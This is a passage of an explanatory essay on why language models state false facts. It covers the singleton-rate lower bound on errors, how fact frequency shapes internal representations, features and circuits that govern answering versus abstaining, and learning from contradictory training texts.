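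Frequency seems to matter less when the prompt includes the relevant text. *MemoReason* (2026), a study of reasoning over documents, replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much accuracy fell. If a model relied heavily on its memory of familiar names, accuracy should have fallen more on documents with frequent names. OLMo-3-7B-Think showed no clear relationship between name frequency and the drop in accuracy (a correlation of −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03). But Gu and colleagues found some advantage for frequent answers even when they supplied a passage containing the answer.

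### From population averages to individual people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked step by step how language models learn facts. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then trained small models, typically with 44 million parameters, on short biographies of these people. To distinguish knowledge from memorized sentences, they tested each person's attributes in sentence patterns that the model had never seen with that person.

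Learning went through three phases. The model soon learned how common each attribute value was in the whole population, such as the share of people who had studied statistics, and gave everyone the same probabilities. This is frequency matching for the population, not for any individual. The loss then stopped falling for a long time. The model began to connect particular people with particular attributes only after this plateau.

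The plateau grew longer almost in proportion to the number of people. A model has to see several biographies of the same person before the data show that attributes belong to individuals. It also has to develop the internal connections that carry information from a name to where the attribute appears in the sentence. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau (attention determines which earlier tokens influence the next prediction). The plateau then disappeared.

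An uneven distribution of mentions also shortened the plateau, because the model could develop those connections on a few frequently mentioned people and then apply them to everyone else. After the plateau, the uneven distribution became a disadvantage because the model learned about the least-mentioned people last, which limited its total knowledge.

The same experiment shows how wrong guesses arise about strangers, meaning people absent from the training data. The best prediction for a stranger is the population average, and the model's predictions were close to this during the plateau. Once it began to learn about individuals, it also began to give strangers specific, wrong attributes with too much confidence. It was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned, so known and unknown people could still be distinguished across the population. However, everyone in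 the training data appeared repeatedly, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a single mention.

Teaching the model about more people afterwards did not easily fix the problem. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned it on new individuals, it lost much of the information it had stored about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies made up for only part of this loss.

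### Estimating how much the corpus leaves out

Nobody can list the facts that a corpus lacks, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how often a new observation will be of a kind not seen before. Suppose a reader picks ten statements of people's birthdays at random from everything ever written. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other three are each about a different ordinary person. Three of the ten statements are about people who appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is a 30% chance that the next statement will be about somebody new.

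We can see why this works by treating each of the ten statements in turn as the next one to arrive and checking whether the other nine already mention the person it is about. They do if the statement is about Einstein, but not if it is about one of the three ordinary people, so the person is new three times out of ten.

With only ten observations the estimate is crude, but it improves quickly with more. In the supplement to their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues show that at least 99% of the time, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the true probability for 10,000 observations, and within about 0.06 points for 100 million.

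The singleton rate applies the same idea to training data. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data, divided by the number of training examples, and it leaves out examples that say "I don't know". In the example, three of the five people appear once and there are ten statements, so the singleton rate is 30%. Dividing by the number of people would wrongly give 60%. For the bridges, the method uses the number of facts in case C to estimate how often a question will belong to case D.

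### The Arbitrary Facts theorem

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to set a minimum on how often a calibrated base model states falsehoods. Their model of the world has a collection of questions, some of which come up more often than others. Each question has one correct answer, which chance has picked from a list of possible answers, independently of all the others. No pattern connects the questions, so knowing a thousand birthdays gives no help with the next. A training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The theorem says that whatever procedure turns $N$ such examples into a language model, with a probability of at least 99%,

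$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's responses that are false, when questions come up as often as they do in the training distribution.
- $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate.
- $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. A birthday has 364, so this correction is 2/364, or about 0.005.
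- The term with $N$ allows for bad luck in which examples reached the training data. It shrinks as the data grow.
- $\delta$ is the miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. Here the threshold that defines it is $1/\min|E|$, or 1/364 for birthdays.

Suppose that the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.2. The minimum then depends on the amount of data as follows.

| Birthday statements in training | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
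|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ |

At 10,000 statements, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is negative, so every possible error rate satisfies it. With this singleton rate, the bound becomes positive at about 330,000 statements.

The proof uses a task that is easier than writing answers, which is recognizing correct ones. A classifier receives a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half random false ones. It accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above a threshold. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model has no information about it, so the true date might as well have been drawn at random after training. If the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 possible dates, it therefore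 accepts the true one with a probability of 100/365, and it accepts a random false one equally often. Its error rate on this person is one half, however many dates it accepts.

Over all the statements, the classifier's error rate is at least half the probability that a question is missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues prove separately that a model's rate of false statements is at least twice the classifier's error rate, apart from the small corrections and $\delta$. Apart from those same terms, the model's rate of false statements is therefore at least the probability of a missing question, which the singleton rate estimates.

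These errors come from facts that the training data never state, so an ideal learner that perfectly remembered every fact that appears once would still make them. Readers can easily miss this because the introduction to the 2025 paper loosely describes the result as hallucination on at least 20% of birthday facts when 20% appear once. Ye and colleagues' figures suggest that real models also forget many facts that appear once, which causes additional errors.

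### Why a calibrated base model guesses

After the words "her birthday is", a document nearly always gives a date rather than "I don't know", because people who don't know a birthday seldom write about it. Developers have usually trained models on about one pass through the corpus, so a rare birthday is usually new to the model when it appears in training. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, its loss on the date is $\ln 365$, or 5.9 nats. If it puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% over the days, its loss is 10.5 nats. Training therefore favours the even spread. When a user asks for the birthday, the model samples from that spread and gives a specific date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

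Kalai and colleagues construct a perfectly calibrated model to show that their lower bound on the error rate cannot be raised much. The model reproduces every answer in the training data. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training distribution, and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the example with 100 million statements, its error rate is at most about 0.201, so the lowest error rate possible for a calibrated model is between 0.180 and about 0.201.

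A model that remembers the same answers but always says "I don't know" about the rest never states a falsehood, and the theorem allows this. The model puts all its probability on responses above the threshold, namely the dates it remembers and "I don't know". If the training texts always give a date, the training distribution puts only 80% of its probability on those responses, because the other 20% belongs to birthdays the model has never seen and to which it gives no probability. The miscalibration $\delta$ is therefore 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate of 0.2 and leaves a minimum error rate of zero.

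The theorem rules out only a model that is both calibrated to such texts and free of errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers can move a chatbot in that direction during post-training by giving up some calibration to the corpus, but the usual scoring rules reward guessing.

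It would be easy to detect when a perfectly calibrated model was guessing a birthday, because its repeated answers would scatter over the whole year. Guessing was harder to detect in the models that Zucchet and colleagues trained, because their guesses about unfamiliar people were more concentrated than the evidence justified.

### Where real facts depart from the theorem

Many real facts follow patterns. In PopQA, Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high regardless of the subject's popularity. Names often hint at a country, and a model can do well by choosing a common answer. On questions about a film's director, accuracy rose clearly with popularity. A bridge's opening year falls between these two in how easy it is to guess. A document that dates the railway over the bridge to 1910 rules out most years but doesn't give the exact one, so a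 model that has learned such connections would make fewer errors than the theorem implies.

The minimum error rate also depends on the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer, so the correction $2/\min|E|$ equals 2 and the formula gives no minimum. A question with ten possible answers has nine wrong ones, so the correction is 0.22, which still exceeds a singleton rate of 0.2. Because the formula uses the smallest number of wrong answers for any question in the collection, it is informative only when every question has many wrong answers, as with birthdays.

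The theorem also assumes that each fact is stated in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be stated in several ways. But Zucchet and colleagues cite earlier work on invented biographies, which found that a model trained on too few different wordings memorizes sentences and can't use the facts in them elsewhere. Ten copies of one obituary may therefore teach a model less than ten independently written ones.

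When a corpus contains many copies of the same texts, the singleton rate is likely to understate how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate requires independent observations. If thirty newspapers print the same obituary, the person it describes no longer counts as a singleton, and the rate falls although the corpus covers no additional people. User questions can make the understatement worse, because the theorem assumes that users ask about each subject as often as the texts mention it, while real users may ask more often about themselves, their relatives and local bridges.

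Finally, the theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors. This makes the result stronger in one respect, because it shows that falsehoods would arise even from a perfect corpus. Real corpora contain errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in practice. But the assumption also means that the theorem doesn't cover case B, where the training data gives conflicting answers to a question.

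### Changing the singleton rate by experiment

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate and measured how often models stated falsehoods. They worked from an earlier version of the theorem, in which Kalai and Santosh Vempala called the singleton rate the monofact rate and did not include questions or abstentions. That version's allowance for chance is also much smaller, about 0.06 for 10,000 examples at 99% confidence, so experiments of that size are large enough to test it.

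Miao and Kearns first tested bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by controlling how many times each statement appeared. As the singleton rate increased, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. That share could stay so far below the singleton rate only because miscalibration rose too.

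The next experiment raised miscalibration while holding the singleton rate fixed, by giving extra weight to a random part of the training data. In some cases, giving extra weight to about 6% of the statements halved the rate of falsehoods. The models became overconfident about those statements, repeated them more often and assigned less probability to doubtful combinations.

In a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training reduced falsehoods by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased falsehoods, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8–10%. GPT-2 is more like current chatbots than T5 is, because it also only predicts the next token, so the 8–10% reduction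 is probably the better guide to the effect in chatbots.

These results support the direction of the theorem's claims more than its exact form. Miao and Kearns did not try to verify the inequality itself, since the strength of each effect changed with the model and the data. They also fine-tuned existing models rather than pretraining new ones. The February 2026 journal version lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala, so people with a stake in the theorem appear to have reviewed its test.

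Miao and Kearns measured falsehoods in biographies that the models wrote freely, so an overconfident model could avoid mistakes by writing about the people it had learned best. A chatbot can't switch subjects this way when someone asks when a particular bridge opened. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for a specific person's details, repeating training examples left its accuracy roughly unchanged, while ordinary training continued to improve it.

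## How a model registers that a name or fact is familiar

Since ideal output probabilities don't show how often a fact appeared in training, researchers have looked for a trace of that frequency elsewhere in the model. A language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each of a few dozen successive layers. The last layer's activations for the last token determine the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can record activations at any layer and alter them while the model runs. They have used both methods to look for a familiarity signal, which is internal activity that is stronger for names and facts that appeared often in training, and to test whether such a signal affects whether the model answers.

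### Simple maps from subjects to facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared the internal structure of three models with counts from their training texts. They split each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays" and trumpet. The calculation that leads a model from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" runs through many layers, and no short formula describes it exactly. For some relations, though, one short formula comes close for nearly every subject:

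$$o \approx W s + b.$$

Here $s$ is the list of activations for the subject in a middle layer, and $o$ is the list the model uses to produce the object. $W$ is a table of multipliers, and $b$ is a fixed list of numbers to add. The formula is linear, so doubling a change in $s$ doubles the resulting change in $o$. The same $W$ and $b$ have to map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar.

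To obtain $W$, the researchers calculated how much each number in $o$ would change after a tiny change in each number in $s$, and averaged the results over eight examples of the relation. This average underestimates the true slope, so they multiplied it by a factor chosen separately for each relation. To test the map, they used it to work out which change to the activations for Miles Davis should make the model write "guitar", then made that change and checked the output. The share of such edits that work is the relation's causality score, and Merullo and colleagues treated a score above 0.9 as nearly perfect.

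To get the counts, the researchers searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens of training text behind OLMo, a family of open models, for about 10,000 subjects and objects, and recorded how often a subject and its object appeared in the same stretch of text. OLMo's developers also publish versions of the model from several points in training, so the researchers could track both a relation's count and its causality score as training progressed. Above a certain average count, the maps were consistently good.

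| Model | Average number of times subject and object appear together |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | about 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | about 4,000 |

It made little difference when in training a relation passed the threshold. Relations that passed it early usually had a good map by then. Causality scores in the OLMo models correlated more closely with how often the subject and object appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared overall. Kandpal and colleagues found the same ordering for accuracy.

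Each threshold is an average over a whole relation, such as every country and its largest city, so it doesn't mean that a particular fact needs a thousand mentions. If the corpus mentions most bridges' opening years only a few times, a good map for opening years may never form, even though a thousand documents give the bridge's year in case A. Good maps sometimes appear below the threshold, and a model can recall facts correctly without a good map. Given a few solved examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but its map for that relation scored only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together an average of 21 times in the corpus.

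### Estimating the counts from inside a model

Merullo and colleagues also tried to infer properties of a model's training data from its internal structure. They trained a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees, to estimate how often a name appears in the corpus. The estimate was based on how well the linear map worked for that example. A second version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer. The researchers tested both versions on relations left out of the training.

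The version with the map measurements estimated how many times an object such as "The Beatles" appears to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Its estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of about eight (an average error of 2.1 on a natural logarithmic scale). With output probabilities alone, the factor was about 67 (an average error of 4.2). The model's internal structure therefore contains some information about frequency that is nearly absent from its output probabilities.

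The method also transferred to a second model, whose training data the random forest had never used. Merullo and colleagues treated that data as secret, but they could check the estimates because both corpora are public. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

| What the forest estimates | Trained on, then tested on | Map measurements | Output probabilities | Always guessing the average |
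|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the object | OLMo, then GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Mentions of the object | GPT-J, then OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo, then GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J, then OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana's name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus. The forest estimated 5,826 when the example was Prince William's mother and 131 when it was Prince Harry's, although Diana is the answer in both cases.

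To estimate how well documented "the bridge opened in 1912" is, a chatbot would need the count for subject and object together, in the lower half of the table. In one direction of transfer, the map measurements predict this count hardly better than guessing the average, and Merullo and colleagues think it is probably too hard to predict from the signals they had. Their method also requires someone to know the right answer beforehand, because one of its inputs is the probability that the map gives to that answer. The experiments show that a researcher can recover rough frequencies from a model, but not whether the model uses the same information when it replies.

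Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, report a broader but rougher correspondence between Wikipedia page views and familiarity signals from inside 22 open models, which had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The average rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the names identically. Page views measure how many people look a subject up, which is only a stand-in for how many documents mention it.

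### When unfamiliar text unsettles a model

Familiarity also seems to affect how stable a model's other judgements are. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models to label true statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words as true, false or neither. They then asked again after giving the models a list of 100 statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some lists came from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"). Others used names the researchers had generated ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

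With fiction in the prompt, the typical model no longer accepted 27% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. With generated names, the figure was between 51% and 53%. For word definitions, it was 34% with fiction and between 49% and 67% with generated words. In 15 of the 21 models, rare words such as "ptomaine" and "nard" recurred among the statements that the model no longer accepted.

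Dies and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they inferred familiarity from the type of statement. The models' token probabilities supported this inference, as they were lowest for the generated statements. But a hundred sentences full of made-up words could affect a model for reasons other than unfamiliarity. They resemble a puzzle or a game in which "neither true nor false" is a reasonable reply to anything that follows.

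In a parallel experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize true statements from a language model's activations, then retrained it with the fictional or generated statements labelled as true. Fewer than 8% of its judgements changed. Because the language model was given no new text, only the classifier could change, so the small figures don't show that the models kept their beliefs while changing their answers.

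### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers can test more directly whether familiarity affects answering by changing a familiarity signal and observing the model's reply. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as the sum of a small number of entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, usually called a feature, is a direction in activation space, and many features have a recognizable meaning.

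They began by sorting the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown. A name was known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. For example, a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85.

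The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

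To test whether the features affect answering, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names while adding the unknown-name direction to its activations. The model declined almost every question, and the same intervention made it decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they instead altered the model's parameters so that no component could write in that direction, it declined far less often. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to invent details about "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

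These interventions were about twice the size of the activations they modified, so any disturbance that strong might have produced the refusals. The researchers also added random features of the same size for comparison, which makes that explanation less likely. The experiment with altered parameters is perhaps more informative, because it removed something the model already had. It suggests that the unknown-name direction contributes to ordinary refusals.

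The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had no training in saying "I don't know". The model therefore distinguished known from unknown names before post-training, and the chat version used this distinction when declining to answer. When a model recalls a fact, certain attention heads (components that copy information from one token to another) carry the fact from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name direction weakened these heads' attention to the name, which is one way it could affect the answer.

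The researchers defined a known name by what the model could recall about it, and did not count mentions in any corpus. Models can usually recall facts about frequently mentioned names, so the features probably correlate with frequency. But a name that appeared ten thousand times in cinema listings, with no facts attached, might still activate the unknown-name feature.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related arrangement in one of the company's Claude models. A "can't answer" circuit is active by default, and familiar names switch it off. A chatbot built this way declines unless something in the question is familiar, so it doesn't need evidence that it lacks the answer. But a familiar name can switch the circuit off even when the model doesn't have the particular fact the user asked for.

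### An early push to answer and a late correction

Other researchers have looked for the components that decide between answering and abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured a model's preference just before it wrote its first word. They compared the score of the leading token that would begin an answer with the score of the leading token that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference is the commit-abstain margin:

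$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

On one question with no definite answer, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, meaning its leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as its leading abstention token. Across ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one with a probability of 0.81 on average. This probability is called the AUROC, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The margin still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

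A model's final activations are a sum of contributions from its attention heads and its other main components, the MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. The margin can therefore be split into the same components' contributions. To find which components mattered, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each one's output by an adjustable factor between 0 and 1. They set the factors to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then steadily pushed every factor toward 0 and, in a separate run, toward 1. A component counted as promoting an answer if its factor stayed high despite the push toward 0, and as promoting abstention if its factor stayed low despite the push toward 1. Typically about 5% of components fell into one of these groups.

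The components that promoted an answer tended to be in earlier layers, and contributions in favour of answering built up over the first 80% of the layers even when the model eventually abstained. Later layers corrected for this, but often too little. When the researchers amplified the abstention components up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell from about 30% to 20%, but needless abstentions rose from 32% to about 42%.

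On this account, removing the components that promoted an answer should have made models abstain more, but it mostly made them abstain less. About 32% of the inputs changed from abstaining to answering, and only about 3% changed the other way. This can happen because the sorting procedure selects components that contribute more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so removing them also removes much of the model's ability to distinguish the two.

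That ability was greater than the models' behaviour suggested. A small classifier given each selected component's contribution separately judged 81.4% of questions correctly, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin. A similar classifier given the same number of other components, chosen at random, reached 69.4%. Adding all the contributions into a single margin apparently discards useful information.

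Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that had no definite answer and questions whose accompanying documents didn't contain the answer. The question in case D about the year the bridge opened is different, because an answer exists but the model never learned it. Nobody has yet shown that unfamiliar names act through these same components.

### Raising and lowering confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model's confidence in its answer controls whether it abstains. They turned SimpleQA into a test with four options per question. Models first had to choose one of the four. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

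GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second round. It was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain for each additional 10 points of confidence in its first-round answer. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant text. But accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those GPT-4o answered in the second round. Abstaining strictly on the least confident answers would probably have raised accuracy much more, because first-round confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions.

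The researchers used Gemma 3 27B for the causal test because they needed access to activations. They chose 50 questions the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a "high confidence" direction. They then added or subtracted this direction, at no more than 6% of the size of the model's activations, while Gemma answered 500 new questions.

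| Change to Gemma's activations | Share of questions on which it abstained |
|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% |
| None | 28.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% |

The intervention clearly controls abstention, but it is harder to establish that it does so through confidence. The direction came from comparing the model's preference for an answer with its preference for abstaining, so it may partly represent an inclination to choose the fifth option, which is to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a transfer of confidence from abstention to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when that was the fifth option. The transfer of confidence is therefore nearly the same as the change in abstention it is meant to explain.

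The signal that drove Gemma's abstention also predicted correctness only weakly. A classifier trained on the activations just before the answer distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. When the researchers recorded activations at the end of the question, before Gemma had processed the options, they found almost no trace of its later confidence, so in this test confidence developed as the model compared the options. Ferrando and colleagues' features are active as soon as the model has processed the name, so the two experiments probably measured different things.

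A model's stated confidence is also a separate signal. Kumaran and colleagues asked each model to rate its own answer in words, and the ratings helped predict abstention even after they controlled for the output probabilities. The ratings and the probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the activations represent calibration and stated confidence in perpendicular directions, so one can change without the other.

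The effect of any internal signal also depends on how the instructions are worded. In a further test, the researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

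### A familiar name and an unknown detail

Familiarity with a subject is a poor guide when a user asks for a detail that the model hasn't learned. If the bridge in case D has a famous architect, the model recognizes the architect's name, and a circuit that relies on recognition lets it answer. Word order can make this worse. These models process text from left to right, so if the name comes before the rest of the question, the model computes its activations for the name before it has read which detail the user wants.

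The model may then supply something it associates with the name. Given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together, although he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish false answers that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject, like "Chicago", from those that depend on it only weakly, like a random city given for an unfamiliar person.

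The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for 12,293 facts from Wikidata, an open database. To classify each false answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A false answer counted as strongly associated with the subject if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 false answers with a strong association and 7,381 with a weak one.

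The balance between them depended on how popular the subject was, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. These are Llama's results for the least and most popular of three groups of subjects.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | False, strong association | False, weak association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Popular subjects had fewer false answers overall but many more strongly associated ones. If a chatbot could detect and withhold every weakly associated false answer about the most popular subjects, it would answer 66 of every 100 questions about them, and 14 of those answers, about one in five, would still be wrong.

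False answers that are strongly associated with the subject are difficult to detect because the model produces them in nearly the same way as correct answers. In both cases, information flows strongly from the subject to the end of the prompt in the middle layers. By layer 25, Llama's activations for these false answers overlapped with those for correct answers, while weakly associated false answers formed a separate cluster. Cheang and colleagues tested several signals other researchers had proposed for detecting false answers. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating false answers from correct ones in Llama.

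| Signal | False, weak association | False, strong association |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations for the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last two signals could not distinguish strongly associated falsehoods from correct answers. The model gives "Chicago" as high a probability as it gives correct answers, and the subject is just as famous. Fine-tuning a model to decline such questions had the same problem, as the model refused only 33% of them, compared with 82% of the questions that led to weakly associated falsehoods.

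Part of the resemblance comes from the method, because the researchers used attention to the subject to sort the false answers, so strongly associated falsehoods were bound to show strong attention. The overlap in the subject's own activations and in the last token's activations is better evidence, because those measurements were not used directly in the sorting. An AUROC of 0.69 is also above chance, so Llama's activations probably contain some information about truth beyond recall. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may separate the two kinds of answer better.

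A model can also choose a familiar wrong answer when it knows the right one. Abdallah and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions in which all three wrong options were more popular than the correct one. Five models chose the correct option only 52% of the time on questions from the MuSiQue dataset that they had answered correctly without options. When the researchers made "None of the above" the correct option, models in the larger study chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34%.

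Some of the study's more dramatic statistics follow from its design. It reports a correlation of −0.89 between choosing a popular option and being right, but when every wrong option is more popular than the right one, a popular choice is always wrong. Making the wrong options more famous barely changed Llama 3 8B's overall accuracy on MuSiQue, which was 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with popular ones, perhaps because a very famous wrong answer can be easy to rule out. The confidence figures are more relevant to hedging. Averaged across models, confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones.

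### Familiarity with a disputed fact

Cases A and B have the same number of documents about the year the bridge opened, so a signal that reflects only the amount of text about the bridge would be equally strong in both. The signal could help a chatbot distinguish these two cases from case D, unless a mention of a famous architect distorts it, but it would give the chatbot no reason to mention 1913.

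We can learn little about case B from the experiments on familiarity, because they used facts with a single accepted answer. Merullo and colleagues' linear map has one correct object for each subject. Ferrando and colleagues compared a model's answers with Wikidata, so they would have counted a different but well-documented date as wrong. Cheang and colleagues deliberately chose relations with objectively verifiable answers, and Dies and colleagues list disputed claims among the extensions they have not yet tried.

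Recall signals are strong for Obama and Chicago, and they would also be strong for a widely copied error such as the guidebook's misprint.

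## What a model learns when its sources contradict each other

The training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the shares of competing claims in its texts, but real training may not produce that match. In case B, a model might match the 700 to 300 split and give 1912 a probability of about 70%. It might instead exaggerate the majority and give 1912 95% or more, or favour whichever year is true if other facts in the corpus fit that year better.

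Researchers can distinguish these outcomes only if they know exactly what the corpus contains, so most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial texts.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. A typical problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15.

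In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as an answer of 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed one false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which would give 2x + 5 here. Case B is more like the second version, because all 300 dissenting documents give the same year.

Correct and incorrect solutions were equally common and had the same format, so neither frequency nor format could explain why a model might give the correct solutions more than half the probability.

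### Why comparing pairs of answers misleads

Researchers usually test for such a preference by measuring pair accuracy, which is how often the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a single wrong one. The largest model in Krestnikov's main experiment, with 86 million parameters, had a pair accuracy of 87.4% when the errors were random. A model with no preference for the truth can score just as well, so this result alone doesn't show that the model has one.

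Suppose a problem has one correct answer and five possible wrong ones. The model has learned that half of all solutions are correct, but it has not memorized which wrong answer appeared with this problem. It therefore gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 0.5 is greater than 0.1 | 100% |
| Correct answer's share against one wrong answer | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) | 83% |
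| Correct answer's share against all five | 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) | 50% |

Only the last calculation shows that the model splits its probability evenly between right and wrong answers. With more wrong answers, each of these gets less probability, so the correct answer wins the pairwise comparison more easily.

Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that his error generator could have produced for each problem, about 12 on average, and calculated

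$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

Frequency matching gives a share of exactly 50%, however many wrong answers there are.

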